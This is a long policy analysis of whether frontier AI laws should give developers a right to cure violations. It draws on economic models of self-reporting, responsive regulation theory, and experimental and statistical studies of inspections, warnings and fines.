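An enforcer can be lenient to violators who confess, without weakening deterrence, if it sets the reduced sanction at the right level. In Kaplow and Shavell's model (*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, 1994), a violator can either confess and pay a guaranteed sanction r, or stay silent and face a probability p of paying a larger sanction s. Risk-neutral violators confess if r is no more than p × s. The enforcer sets r equal to p × s, so violating costs the same on average as it would without the option to confess, and the same people do it. But the enforcer saves money because it doesn't have to investigate those who confess.

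For the $70 billion developer, this gives a much smaller discount than a right to cure does. If the developer stays silent under the 3% fine, it expects to lose $631.5 million. If it confesses, it is certain to spend the $5 million on the late assessment, so it will confess as long as the reduced fine, r, is no more than $626.5 million. That maximum is about 70% below the full fine but still far more than the $50 million gain.

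The same calculation with the $1 million fine gives a negative number. Silence costs the developer $1.8 million on average and confessing costs $5 million before any sanction, so the state would have to pay the developer $3.2 million to make confessing worthwhile. An ordinary right to cure also discourages confession, because a company that waits for a notice pays for the repair only if the enforcer finds the violation.

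The scheme works less well when violations are rarely detected. If the enforcer catches only 2% of them, a developer that stays silent pays $42.1 million on average even under the 3% fine, and still profits from the violation. The enforcer would have to cut the sanction for confessing, r, to $37.1 million to get a confession, so the developer would break the rule, confess and keep a profit. Permanent harm is less of a problem for this model, because whoever confesses still pays a sanction large enough to deter violations.

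Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, added the benefits of cleaning up after a violation to the analysis of self-reporting. Companies that stay silent clean up only if the enforcer catches them. At a 30% detection rate, seven out of ten silent violators would leave the fault unfixed. If each fault would do another $20 million of damage and costs $5 million to fix, persuading all ten to confess would save society $15 million on each of those seven faults, or $105 million in total.

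The benefit of a right to cure grows as detection gets rarer, because more faults would otherwise remain. It disappears if the harm is complete and permanent, because the company has nothing left to correct. There may be some benefit when a developer releases a model before assessing its risks, but a late assessment can prevent only the harm still to come. The developer also keeps the money it made by releasing early.

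*Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000) describes a similar model by Livernois and McKenna, in which a factory's pollution-control machine comes unplugged. If the fine for the pollution is too high, factories hide the fault and leave the machine off. The regulator may do better with a low fine for the fault and a much higher one for hiding it. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million both for departing from a safety framework and for failing to report an incident. A developer that did both could owe both penalties, but the extra million would add little to the cost of hiding an incident.

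### Forgiving a violation once

Forgiveness can also give a company something to lose. In 1988 Winston Harrington tried to explain why American companies mostly obeyed pollution rules even though regulators seldom fined them. In an average year, according to Heyes, Connecticut had about 800 known violations and penalized 21 of them, with an average penalty of $221.

Harrington answered that regulators could divide companies into two groups according to their last inspection. Companies that passed go into a favoured group. If an inspector next finds a violation, they pay nothing but move into a disfavoured group, where a further violation brings the maximum fine. A disfavoured company that passes an inspection returns to the favoured group, so it complies partly to regain the more lenient treatment.

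A simple version shows how much this can achieve. Suppose the large developer could gain $50 million from a violation every year, faces a 30% chance of inspection in either group, and values next year's money at 90% of this year's. Leave out the cure cost. Let D be the value of being in the favoured group instead of the disfavoured one. The favoured company gains $50 million this year by violating, while the disfavoured one complies. Each has a 30% chance of changing places, so on average 40% of the gap between them remains next year:

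D = $50 million + 0.9 × 0.4 × D

This gives D = $78.1 million. By complying, a disfavoured company gains a 30% chance of winning that amount back next year, which is worth $21.1 million today. The expected fine has to cover only the remaining $28.9 million, so a fine of about $96 million is enough to make the company comply. Without the two groups, the fine would have to be $167 million. The company still violates whenever it is in the favoured group, which is about half the time.

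So Harrington's method can make a medium-sized fine work better, but it cannot make a $1 million fine effective. It also helps less when detection is rare. With a 5% chance of inspection, using the groups reduces the fine needed from $1 billion to $763 million. The method also depends on repeated dealings with the regulator, and a company that can make its fortune with one early release has little reason to care how the regulator will treat it next year. If that release does permanent harm, the regulator will have forgiven the company's most serious violation.

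According to Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, the model's results may not hold if the regulator doesn't know the companies' compliance costs. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, also found that people in a laboratory responded less sharply than the model predicts.

The Texas right to cure, which a company can apparently use again and again, does not treat past violators more strictly. Colorado's exception for repeated violations comes closer to doing so. Harrington's argument supports forgiving a company once and then watching it more closely, which is a much narrower policy than a permanent right to cure.

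### Warnings and the overworked enforcer

The model that most resembles a right to cure comes from Norway, where the pollution authority normally sends a warning letter and prosecutes only companies that ignore it. Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, asked why a company would comply before the letter arrives. In their model, inspectors check every company in every period, and a company saves nothing by waiting for the warning because it then has to pay the normal cost of complying plus the cost of proving that it has complied.

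Warnings protect the regulator's budget for prosecutions. In Nyborg and Telle's example, 1,000 companies each face a compliance cost of $20,000, and the regulator has $100,000 for prosecutions. It can obtain a penalty from each violator of twice what it spends on the case. With ten violators, it can spend $10,000 on each and obtain a $20,000 penalty, just enough to make compliance worthwhile. With more than ten, the penalties fall below the cost of complying, and other companies notice and stop complying until all of them are in violation.

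Companies in this example try to comply but fail by accident 0.8% of the time. That produces an average of eight violators per period, with an 18% chance of more than ten. If companies get a warning and a second attempt, only those that fail twice need prosecuting, and the chance of losing control falls almost to zero.

This is a good argument for cure periods in broad laws like those of Texas and Colorado, but a weaker one for frontier laws, where the enforcer has only a few large developers to penalise. Even so, a single case against a very rich company could use up a small office's budget. If the developer in the earlier example faced a $2.1 billion fine, it would be worth spending up to $210 million on lawyers to cut its chance of paying from 30% to 20%. Heyes discusses several models in which higher fines backfire because companies spend more on contesting or avoiding them.

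Nyborg and Telle acknowledge that warnings may be less useful where detection is the main problem. Suppose compliance costs $5 million and proving a late cure costs another $0.5 million. If the enforcer catches everyone, waiting costs $5.5 million, so the company complies on time. At a 30% detection rate, waiting costs $1.65 million on average, so the company waits. Nyborg and Telle also assume that a company gains less from the delay than it spends on proving the cure. A developer that earned $50 million from an early release would gain far more than the $0.5 million it spent on proof.

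### Conditions that could restore the deterrent

Legislators could keep a right to cure but limit who gets it and on what terms, for example by allowing each company only one cure. Suppose the large developer has a 10% chance of making an honest mistake later that the enforcer catches. If it has already used its cure, it will pay the full fine for that mistake. A deliberate violation today has a 30% chance of using up the cure. Under the 3% fine, that adds 0.3 × 0.1 × $2.1 billion, or $63 million, to the violation's expected cost, which is enough to deter the developer. Under the $1 million fine, it adds only $30,000.

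The limit would have to apply to the whole corporate group, because otherwise a developer could set up a new subsidiary to get a new cure. Heyes cites evidence that large American companies similarly put environmentally risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets. The limit would also be hard on an honest company with many unclear duties, which might use up its cure in the first year.

Another condition would require the company to surrender what it gained from the violation, but this removes the temptation only if the enforcer catches almost everyone. At a 30% detection rate, the developer would expect to pay 0.3 × $55 million, or $16.5 million, for a violation worth $50 million. If the fine were $1 million, a developer that was caught would refuse the cure and pay the fine, since that is cheaper than giving up $50 million. The enforcer would also have to work out how much a company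 earned by releasing a model a few weeks early.

A law could also deny the right to cure to companies that knew of a violation and hid it. Under the 3% fine, the developer would then report the violation, because the $5 million repair is much cheaper than the expected cost of hiding it. But if it could keep the $50 million, it would still break the rule on purpose, report itself the next day and make $45 million after paying for the repair. The condition should apply only to violations the company knew about. Otherwise the small firm that honestly misread the rule would lose its protection for failing to report a mistake it hadn't noticed.

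The conditions work better together. The table shows the large developer's expected profit from a deliberate violation and the small firm's expected profit from its project, if each chooses its cheapest response when caught. When the number is negative, the developer complies or the small firm gives up its project.

| Rule | Large developer, $1 million fine | Large developer, 3% fine | Honest small firm, $30 million fine |
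|---|---|---|---|
| No right to cure | $48.2 million | −$581.5 million | −$1.05 million |
| Unlimited right to cure | $48.5 million | $48.5 million | $1.95 million |
| One cure per company | $48.5 million | −$14.5 million | $1.65 million |
| Cure only if the company surrenders its gain | $48.2 million | $33.5 million | $1.75 million |
| No cure for violations it knew about and hid | $48.2 million | $45 million | $1.95 million |
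| Both surrender and no cure for hidden violations | $48.2 million | −$5 million | $1.75 million |

With the last rule, the large developer complies under the 3% fine and the honest small firm goes ahead with its project. The developer would lose $5 million by violating and confessing, and far more on average by staying silent. This holds as long as the enforcer catches at least 2.4% of hidden violations. None of the conditions changes the developer's decision under the $1 million fine.

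Giving up the gain also doesn't undo permanent harm. A developer might make $50 million from a release that does $1 billion of damage, and giving up the $50 million would leave almost all of the loss with the victims. A right to cure would therefore need an exception for irreversible harm. The law should probably list the violations covered by that exception in advance, starting with missed warnings of imminent danger, to keep companies from taking chances on what a judge will decide later.

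## The case for cooperation first, and the objections to it

The calculations so far assume that a company breaks a rule whenever doing so is profitable. Many inspectors don't believe this. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) described a long dispute between regulators, who mostly relied on persuasion, and scholars, who mostly thought companies obeyed only under threat. The book's proposed resolution, also called responsive regulation, is probably the best-developed theory of correcting first and penalising later, but it falls well short of supporting an unlimited right to cure.

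### Why companies break rules

In 1984 the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz gave three explanations of why companies break rules: they calculate that they will profit, they disagree with the rule, or they are too badly organised to follow it. If a developer skips a test it promised in its safety framework, it may have wanted to release its model before a rival did, its scientists may have thought the test measured nothing useful, or a reorganisation may have left nobody in charge of the test.

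Kagan and Scholz thought an enforcer should punish the calculating company, reason with the one that disagrees and advise the incompetent one. A cure period suits the incompetent company best. It also gives the company that disagrees some time to make its case, but it lets the calculating company break the law once without being punished.

Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, in *Going by the Book* (1982), examined what happens when inspectors treat every company as a calculating one. A factory inspector who enforces every regulation may overlook worse dangers that the rulebook doesn't mention. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, quotes their warning that such an inspector also "alienates the regulated enterprise and encourages noncooperative attitudes". Companies then teach one another how to resist in court and exploit loopholes, and officials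 write ever narrower rules to close them. An attorney general who sued over every late document would probably get documents on time, but litigators would draft them to reveal as little as possible.

Much of Ayres and Braithwaite's evidence comes from Braithwaite's interviews and observation in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. He often saw nursing-home managers agree to expensive improvements when they faced no legal penalty. He also often heard people talk about responsibility and then do nothing. A director of nursing sees the residents every day, but an executive who sets the release date of an AI model may never meet anyone the release harms. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite experiments in which large rewards or obvious threats made children and students less inclined to behave well on their own later. It is hard to guess how far those results apply to a company's board.

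### Persuasion first, with severe penalties in reserve

Ayres and Braithwaite picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most enforcement takes place, officials try to persuade a company to comply. If it refuses, they send a warning letter, then seek a civil penalty, then prosecute, then suspend its licence, and then revoke the licence permanently. If the company begins to cooperate, they move back down. Persuasion comes first partly because it takes few resources, whereas a highly punitive mining inspectorate, they write, will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. The other reason is that threats can spoil the goodwill of people who meant to comply anyway.

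This patience works only if officials can escalate to a severe penalty, with milder ones in between. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station's owners know that. Without penalties that rise over time, a company gains by holding out and negotiating, since it postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions.

By this standard, California's frontier law has the base of the pyramid and very little above it. A company with annual revenue of $70 billion takes in the maximum penalty for one violation in about seven and a half minutes. The EU comes closer to a full pyramid, with steps from dialogue and binding commitments up to large fines and the withdrawal of a model.

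The theory does not justify a low maximum penalty without a right to cure. Ayres and Braithwaite criticised the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety agency, for "flea-bite fines" that destroyed cooperation and deterred nobody. Fining a very large developer $1 million for its first late document might have the same effect.

It also does not justify the Texas clause. In the pyramid, officials decide how long to keep persuading a company and can respond to what it did last time. Officials in Texas can do neither, because the clause fixes the period at 60 days.

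### A game that the two sides play every year

Scholz reached a similar recommendation without assuming that companies have a conscience. In his model, a company and an agency meet repeatedly, say once a year. Each time, the company complies or evades and the agency enforces flexibly or strictly, neither knowing what the other will do. His example, based loosely on two Californian pollution cases, gives the company's yearly cost and the tons of pollution prevented.

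| | Agency is flexible | Agency is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | $2 million; 100 tons | $4 million; 125 tons |
| Company evades | $1 million; 50 tons | $3 million; 75 tons |

In any single year, the company saves $1 million by evading and the agency prevents another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other does. So the company evades, the agency is strict, and both do worse than if the company had complied and the agency had been flexible.

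The agency can avoid this by playing tit for tat. It is flexible in the first year and after any year in which the company complied, and strict after any year in which the company evaded. Suppose the company values next year's money at 80% of this year's. Complying every year costs it $10 million in today's money, while evading every other year costs $11.7 million. Evading every year costs $13 million, because the agency is strict every year after the first. The company therefore complies out of self-interest.

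Under tit for tat, a company that evades faces a year of strict enforcement, even if it complies during that year. A right to cure could bar the agency from retaliating in this way. If the agency had to be flexible again as soon as the company corrected the fault, the company could evade for a year at a cost of $1 million, comply for a year at $2 million and then start again. Its total cost would be $7.2 million, $2.8 million less than an honest company pays. In Scholz's account, the agency has to be both vengeful and forgiving, but an unlimited right to cure would allow it only to forgive. Colorado's exception for repeated violations would restore some of the agency's power to retaliate.

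### When nobody is sure what compliance looks like

Ayres and Braithwaite recommend relying heavily on persuasion where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. AI seems to fit that description. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and notes the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. A developer may honestly not know whether its risk assessment is good enough, and the attorney general may not know either.

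Companies also know things that officials don't. Scholz describes a Californian manufacturer that persuaded the local air-pollution agency that switching to a thicker oil would reduce emissions more than the scrubber the law required. The switch saved the company millions of dollars and made the air cleaner. A developer might likewise replace a test it had promised with a better one, and a strict enforcer would penalise it for the improvement. SB 53 partly deals with this by letting developers amend their frameworks, but a developer could improve the test and forget to amend its framework.

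Fear of penalties can also stop people from telling officials about problems. Braithwaite watched coal-mine safety directors and directors of nursing take inspectors aside to point out dangers that head office had refused to pay to fix. Inspectors who behaved like friendly persuaders heard much more than those who behaved like police. An AI developer's safety staff might be equally willing to talk. However, Ayres and Braithwaite add that people inform on others partly to avoid punishment themselves, and that an agency that never punishes removes that reason.

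These arguments apply only to duties that are uncertain. What counts as an adequate assessment of catastrophic risk is an open scientific question, but companies don't need a cure period to understand a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. A legislature that accepted the argument from new technology could give companies time to correct a weak assessment and still penalise a late incident report at once.

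Some regulators have enforced new rules strictly at first. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes officials who did this with new energy-efficiency requirements and became more flexible once they knew how companies behaved and whether they were willing to comply. Scholz suspected that new agencies are often too strict because they haven't yet learned what level of enforcement works. A strict start probably helps most when officials know what they want companies to do and companies are waiting to see whether officials will enforce the rules. It is riskier when the first case would depend on a question that scientists haven't settled.

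Still, a lawsuit that reaches judgment produces a public ruling that every developer can read, whereas when a company agrees on a cure through letters with the attorney general, only that company learns what the law requires. An enforcer could get much of the same benefit by publishing each notice and explaining what it accepted as a cure.

The argument in the legislatures has usually been simpler, between Capriglione's promise to business and the complaint that the consequences are too weak. Ferraro and Saber describe the Texas act as a middle path that other states may copy. *The California Report* takes no side on particular bills, and the safe harbours in its summary would protect outside evaluators, not developers.

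### Telling good faith from calculation

An enforcer who wants to be patient with honest companies has to be able to recognise them. Scholz reports that many of the OSHA inspectors interviewed for Bardach and Kagan's study had been duped at least once by a company that began evading the rules after years of cooperation had made inspections casual. Because serious violations are hard to find, inspectors judge a company partly by its managers' attitude and competence and by the general state of the workplace. A large developer with a good compliance department can make an excellent impression on all these points.

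Ayres and Braithwaite noticed that executives show inspectors their most responsible side. One nursing home inspector told Braithwaite that managers cared about money but could hardly admit it, so the inspector appealed to their concern for residents. Ayres and Braithwaite are optimistic about this, since managers who act responsibly in front of an inspector may end up keeping their promises. But it also means that what a company says in a meeting is poor evidence of its good faith.

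An attorney general may not be able to tell from public facts why a company broke the law. If the Midas Project is right that OpenAI's missing risk tiers broke the law, the same web page could result from an honest disagreement about the law, a failure to keep two documents consistent, or a decision that the tiers weren't worth the trouble.

Ayres and Braithwaite answer that the enforcer doesn't need to know the motive. It can ask the company to fix the fault and see whether it does. An honest company will fix it, and a calculating one will too if the next step in enforcement is severe enough. This is a good answer as long as the enforcer can tell whether the company has complied.

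Scholz's model gives a rough idea of how quickly the agency has to find out what a company did. In his example, cooperation lasts only if the company values the next round at 50% or more of the present one. With yearly rounds, the company values the next round at 80% of the present one, so cooperation can last. If the agency takes two years to find out, that value falls to 64%. At four years it is 41%, and the company does better by evading. If the agency never finds out, the company gains by cheating. The yearly audits in Illinois could therefore do more for cooperative enforcement than changing the length of the cure period would. Whistleblowers could also help the agency find out sooner.

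Scholz quotes an encouraging estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked at the American price-control office during the Second World War, as do Ayres and Braithwaite. Bowles thought that 20% of companies would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey if the threat to the 5% was convincing. An article from the Cato Institute (2024) traces the estimate to a wartime ban on driving for pleasure, which officers could hardly enforce because they couldn't tell a leisurely ride from a visit to a sick relative. *Building Better Compliance*, in the *Texas Law Review*, argues that corporate enforcement still depends too much on "aphorisms and hunches". Even if the split were accurate, it would be of little use for frontier AI, because 5% of, say, ten developers is less than one company.

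Patience can also be unfair to companies that act in good faith. *What Are the Perils of Voluntary Compliance?* warns that when the state does little monitoring and enforcement, many people go on obeying while others don't, and the gap between them grows. A developer that finishes its risk assessment before release may lose customers to a rival that waits for a notice.

### Regulators who get too close, and penalties that never come

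Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the conditions that help officials and companies cooperate also encourage capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they supervise. The usual precautions are to limit officials' discretion, rotate them between posts and have one agency supervise several industries, all of which make cooperation harder.

This problem is extreme in frontier AI. Scholz, citing Bardach and Kagan, reports 1,515 sites for each OSHA inspector and 63 for each inspector in California's milk and dairy division, which had a more cooperative reputation. A single official could know every large frontier developer and would quickly learn which companies keep their word, but might well hope to work for one of them.

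A statutory right to cure leaves less room for favoritism than discretionary leniency does. If every company gets the same 60 days, an attorney general can't reserve that time for friends. But officials still have to decide whether a company has cured the violation, and they may do so in private. Ayres and Braithwaite's own remedy is to let public interest groups take part in the negotiations. In an AI case, such a group could be allowed to see the notice and the company's proof, and to object before the attorney general closes the case.

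Escalation may also fail because politicians don't want it. Parker (2006), in *The “Compliance” Trap*, studied cartel enforcement in Australia, where treating cartels as a serious moral wrong lacked political support. Companies were likely to think it unfair when the regulator tried to make them feel they had done wrong. Large businesses that see enforcement as illegitimate are likely to lobby for a weaker regulator. Parker expected most regulators in that position to avoid the conflict by enforcing the law softly and ineffectively.

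Official support for enforcement can collapse and recover within a few years. Ayres and Braithwaite report that the US Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act fell to 27% of their 1977 peak by 1982, then rose after a backlash to 30% above the 1977 level in 1984. A company deciding in 1981 whether to take a warning seriously would have had to guess how actively the agency would enforce the law over the next few years.

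This makes some of the evidence for the pyramid look weaker. Braithwaite and a colleague compared 96 Australian regulators and found a group that hardly ever used its enormous powers, such as the power to close a business or stop production on an oil rig. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that having such powers lets officials rely on persuasion. But the study couldn't measure whether these regulators achieved their aims, so the officials could instead have been afraid to use their powers.

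Parker's argument doesn't clearly favour punitive enforcement either. A state that lacks the political will to impose a severe penalty after a warning will probably not impose one without a warning. An enforcer who has given a company fair notice and plenty of time to comply may also find it easier to defend the penalty in public, which could help an attorney general whose first large case is against a popular company.

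### A handful of very large companies

In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), Baldwin and Black proposed testing a theory of regulation by whether it helps with the difficulties regulators face in practice. One difficulty for a state attorney general is that a few companies with excellent lawyers make up nearly the whole regulated industry.

In some ways the pyramid suits such an industry. The same developers come back with every new model, so each has a reputation to protect. If the attorney general escalates against one, the others will follow the case closely. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that one well-publicised case could lead an entire industry to take warnings seriously.

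But Ayres and Braithwaite also warned that a regulator may lose its reputation for strength if it loses a case, and that it should be sure of winning when it makes an example of someone. British water-pollution inspectors bluffed for years, hinting at terrible consequences when the actual fines were trivial. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that this would work for long in a country as litigious as the United States. A large AI developer's lawyers will know what penalties the law allows, and the company can afford to challenge them in court.

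Severe sanctions are also harder to use against companies that many people depend on. *Progressive Corporate Criminal Law* (Laufer, 2017) notes that regulators and legislators still question whether some financial institutions are too big to prosecute. *Self-Deception and Regulatory Compliance* (The Regulatory Review, 2016) cites a study suggesting that American penalties for bribing foreign officials may be only a ninth of what they should be at present rates of detection. If the federal government can't make penalties large enough under an established law, a state that caps penalties at $1 million is unlikely to do better.

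Another gap in the theory is that persuasion fails, as Ayres and Braithwaite admit, when a company that cares only about profit expects to deal with the regulator just once. A frontier developer that expects one hugely profitable release may behave the same way, as it would under Harrington's scheme. The enforcer would then need the power to act before the company has made its money, and a 60-day wait would remove that power.

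In defense of responsive regulation, John Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation*, a later summary on his website, that flexible listening is more fundamental than the pyramid of escalating penalties, so a regulator that can't impose severe penalties may still learn a great deal from companies and solve problems with them. This is probably true of honest mistakes, but listening alone gives a calculating company no reason to change.

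The other reply is more useful to a weak enforcer. John Braithwaite proposed a "pyramid of networked escalation" for poor countries that struggle to escalate against powerful corporations, in which the regulator enlists others to add pressure it can't apply alone. An American attorney general could work with other states, or publish a developer's refusal to correct a fault so that its business customers and insurers can react. The European Commission's power to ask for a model's withdrawal could even serve as the top sanction in California's pyramid, though California's attorney general would have no say in when the Commission used it.

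## Experiments and statistical studies of inspections, warnings and fines

Experiments show that inspections make companies behave better afterwards, sometimes even when the inspector almost never fines anyone. Fines seem to do more than inspections alone, because they also improve the behaviour of companies that were not fined. The evidence for this comes mainly from a statistical study of American paper mills, since none of the regulators in the company experiments below chose at random which violators to fine.

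Random selection matters because regulators usually choose whom to inspect. Inspectors often visit a factory after a very bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway, so a before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of the inspection. Comparing inspected factories with uninspected ones is also misleading, because inspectors tend to visit the worst ones. An experiment avoids both problems, but it measures only the effect of what the regulator randomised. In the three company experiments, that was mainly the inspection, together with any warnings and fines that resulted.

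### Random inspections in California, Gujarat and Norway

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state picked at random for a safety inspection with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that it didn't pick. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The study found no loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness, although a sample of this size could miss a small one. This weakens the argument that enforcers should be lenient because inspections drive companies out of business.

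The study provides much less evidence about penalties. A safety inspector can advise a manager, order a repair or start the process that leads to a fine, and every inspected workplace faced all three possibilities. Levine and his co-authors therefore can't say how much of the 9% came from each. To isolate the effect of fines, the state would have had to fine a random half of the violators it caught, which would be hard to defend.

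The second experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a random group of plants, as they describe in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such experiments. In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the regulator was more than twice as likely to cite the plants with extra inspections for breaking pollution standards. But it found no more extreme polluters among them than elsewhere and was no more likely to impose costly penalties. The plants complied only slightly more often, and their average emissions did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

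Duflo and colleagues emphasise that the random inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose for itself, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the ones it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. They used the experiment to fit a model of the regulator's choices, and estimated that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. One could also conclude that a citation has little force if it never leads to a penalty. The two explanations are compatible, since the extra inspections led to few penalties partly because they found few extreme polluters.

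This is good evidence for letting an enforcer choose whom to investigate. But the experiment did not vary the enforcer's freedom to choose whom to penalise, which a right to cure restricts, so it doesn't show that an enforcer should have that freedom too.

The Norwegian experiment is more useful here because Norway's pollution authority warns companies before it penalises them, much as if they had a right to cure. The rules, which covered hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys and electronics, were also new in practice, because the authority had hardly enforced them before 2007.

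*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) reports on an experiment that Telle helped the authority set up. The authority had a list of 1,975 importers and carried out 534 audits between 2007 and 2010, choosing companies at random within groups based on size, type and potential for harm. In 114 audits, an official visited the company and filled in a form. In the other 420, the company filled in the same form itself. The authority also sent a random set of companies a letter announcing that audits would become much more frequent. It audited many companies again the following year so that Telle could see whether they had improved.

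The table gives the share of companies with at least one violation. The margins are approximate 95% ranges calculated from Telle's standard errors.

| Comparison | Violation rates | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any audit the year before, against none | 26% and 41% | −15 points | −23 to −7 |
| Official visit the year before, against no audit | 13% and 41% | −28 points | −38 to −18 |
| Self-audit the year before, against no audit | 29% and 41% | −12 points | −20 to −4 |
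| Letter announcing more audits, against no letter | 41% and 33% | +8 points | −2 to +18 |

Companies improved a great deal after an audit, even though the authority rarely went further than a warning. This is probably the best experimental evidence for correcting first. A company that had ignored a set of rules for years could learn what they required, fix its products and comply the next year, without a court case.

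The letter had no visible effect. After Telle adjusted for the year and the type of company, the difference shrank to 2 points, but the margin of error still allows for a fall of about 10 points. Some companies may not have read the letter or believed it. Telle suggests that companies expected a second chance. If a company knows it will get a warning first, more frequent audits give it little reason to comply before an audit. It may even do better to stay ignorant of the rules and cooperate once the authority finds a violation.

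When the enforcer can inspect only a few companies, audits alone may do little to reduce total violations. If 41% of the 1,975 importers broke the rules, there were roughly 810 violators. Auditing 200 companies would prevent about 30 violations the next year, or less than 4% of the total. To prevent more, the authority would have to audit many more companies or persuade the ones it doesn't audit to comply.

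Telle can't separate the effect of the audit from the effect of what followed it either. He thinks finding a violation would not have been enough on its own, and that companies improved because they feared a sanction if they were caught again. If so, the official visits may have worked better than the self-audits because the authority followed them up more firmly. He also had no record of how serious each violation was.

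In *A dissolving paradox*, Nyborg and Telle (2004) used Norwegian data to examine the common claim that companies obey pollution rules more than the weak penalties can explain. Minor violations, which carried almost no risk of formal sanction, were common, while serious violations, which could lead to harsh punishment, were less so. This is what one would expect if companies comply when the threat of punishment is credible and comply less when they face only a warning, although the data don't prove that the threat was the reason.

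The experiment also gives a reason to check a company's account of its own compliance. Officials found violations at 54% of the companies they visited, whereas only 30% of the self-audits revealed any. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, because the authority chose at random which companies to visit. Some companies may simply have misunderstood the rules. An attorney general who accepts a company's written statement that it has cured a violation is relying on the kind of evidence that revealed violations less often than visits did in Norway.

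### When a small fine made things worse

*A Fine Is a Price*, by Gneezy and Rustichini, reports the best-known experiment on fines. It studied ten Israeli nurseries where parents sometimes collected their children late, so that a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six of the nurseries introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those nurseries roughly doubled. When the nurseries dropped the fine some weeks later, parents kept arriving late as often as they had under the fine.

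This experiment isolates the effect of the fine well, because inspection did not change and the teachers could always see who was late. Ten nurseries are a small sample, but the increase was large enough to be statistically significant.

The usual explanation is that the fine turned the teacher's patience into something parents could buy. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, a project by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues to replicate the study, calls this explanation intuitively powerful. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that a penalty can give people new information. Parents may have worried vaguely about what the nursery would do if they were often late, then learned from the fine that the worst was 10 shekels.

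A French city later fined late parents as well, and lateness decreased. The city had involved parents in designing the scheme and justified it by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the delay and with the family's income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. The city didn't assign the fine at random, so something else may have contributed to the decrease. But fines seem to go wrong mainly when they are small, flat and not backed by a further penalty.

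Both explanations of the Israeli result apply only partly to an AI developer. A developer doesn't need a first fine to learn that California's maximum is $1 million, because the figure is in the statute. An executive also doesn't have to face the people affected by a violation, as a late parent has to face the teacher. The experiment is still a reasonable warning about laws with low maximum fines, because a company that had treated a duty as a responsibility might begin to treat it as an expense.

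### Studies that compare fines with inspections and notices

Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, linked inspections of Pennsylvania manufacturers by OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, to injury records from 1998 to 2005. Injuries fell by 19% to 24% a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty. The researchers found no such fall after inspections without a penalty.

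The fine may not explain the whole difference, because OSHA fines workplaces where the inspector has found something wrong, and a workplace with an unguarded machine has more injuries to prevent than one where the inspector found nothing. An earlier study, *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2010), found that citations over protective equipment prevented the most injuries, and that some inspections led managers to adopt precautions that the rules did not require. Fear of another fine cannot fully explain these extra precautions, so the inspector's attention probably helped too.

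Manufacturers with more than 250 employees showed no improvement even after a penalty. A summary by the law firm Shollenberger Januzzi & Wolfe (2012) suggests that an inspection may cover only a small part of a large business. The penalty may also have been too small for a large company to notice. The first explanation calls for broader inspections and the second for larger fines, but the study doesn't show which is correct.

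*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) comes closest to directly comparing inspections, formal notices and fines. It covers 217 large American pulp and paper mills that had to report their water pollution every month. Between 1988 and 1996, regulators inspected the mills 2,132 times, took 44 formal actions without a fine and imposed 24 fines. The average fine was $48,000, and the smallest was $500.

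Their statistical model predicts whether a mill will exceed its limit in a given month from the inspections, formal actions and fines of the previous two years. Including all three makes it possible to estimate what happened after a fine while holding the number of inspections constant. The model also accounts for each mill's average record and lasting differences between states.

In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about 64% at mills across the state, and in the second year it was still about 27% lower. The fined mill improved hardly more than the other mills in the state. About 2% of mills were in violation in an average month, so a state with ten mills would have 2.4 violations a year, counting each month a mill is in violation as one. One fine would prevent about 1.5 of them in the first year.

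The formal actions without a fine had no detectable effect. These were mainly administrative orders, consent orders and notices of noncompliance, which resemble the first step of a cure procedure. The estimate of their effect on all the mills in a state is fairly precise. Even at the favourable end of its 95% range, one such action had about a sixteenth of the effect of a fine, in the model's units. The range is much wider for the effect on the mill that received the order or notice. That mill may well have corrected the fault, but this would not show up in the results unless the mill also had fewer violations later.

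Earlier research on steel plants had found that enforcement actions other than fines improved compliance. Shimshack and Ward point out that this research left fines out of the analysis. If regulators tend to issue notices and fines in the same periods, a study that counts only the notices will attribute the fines' effect to the notices.

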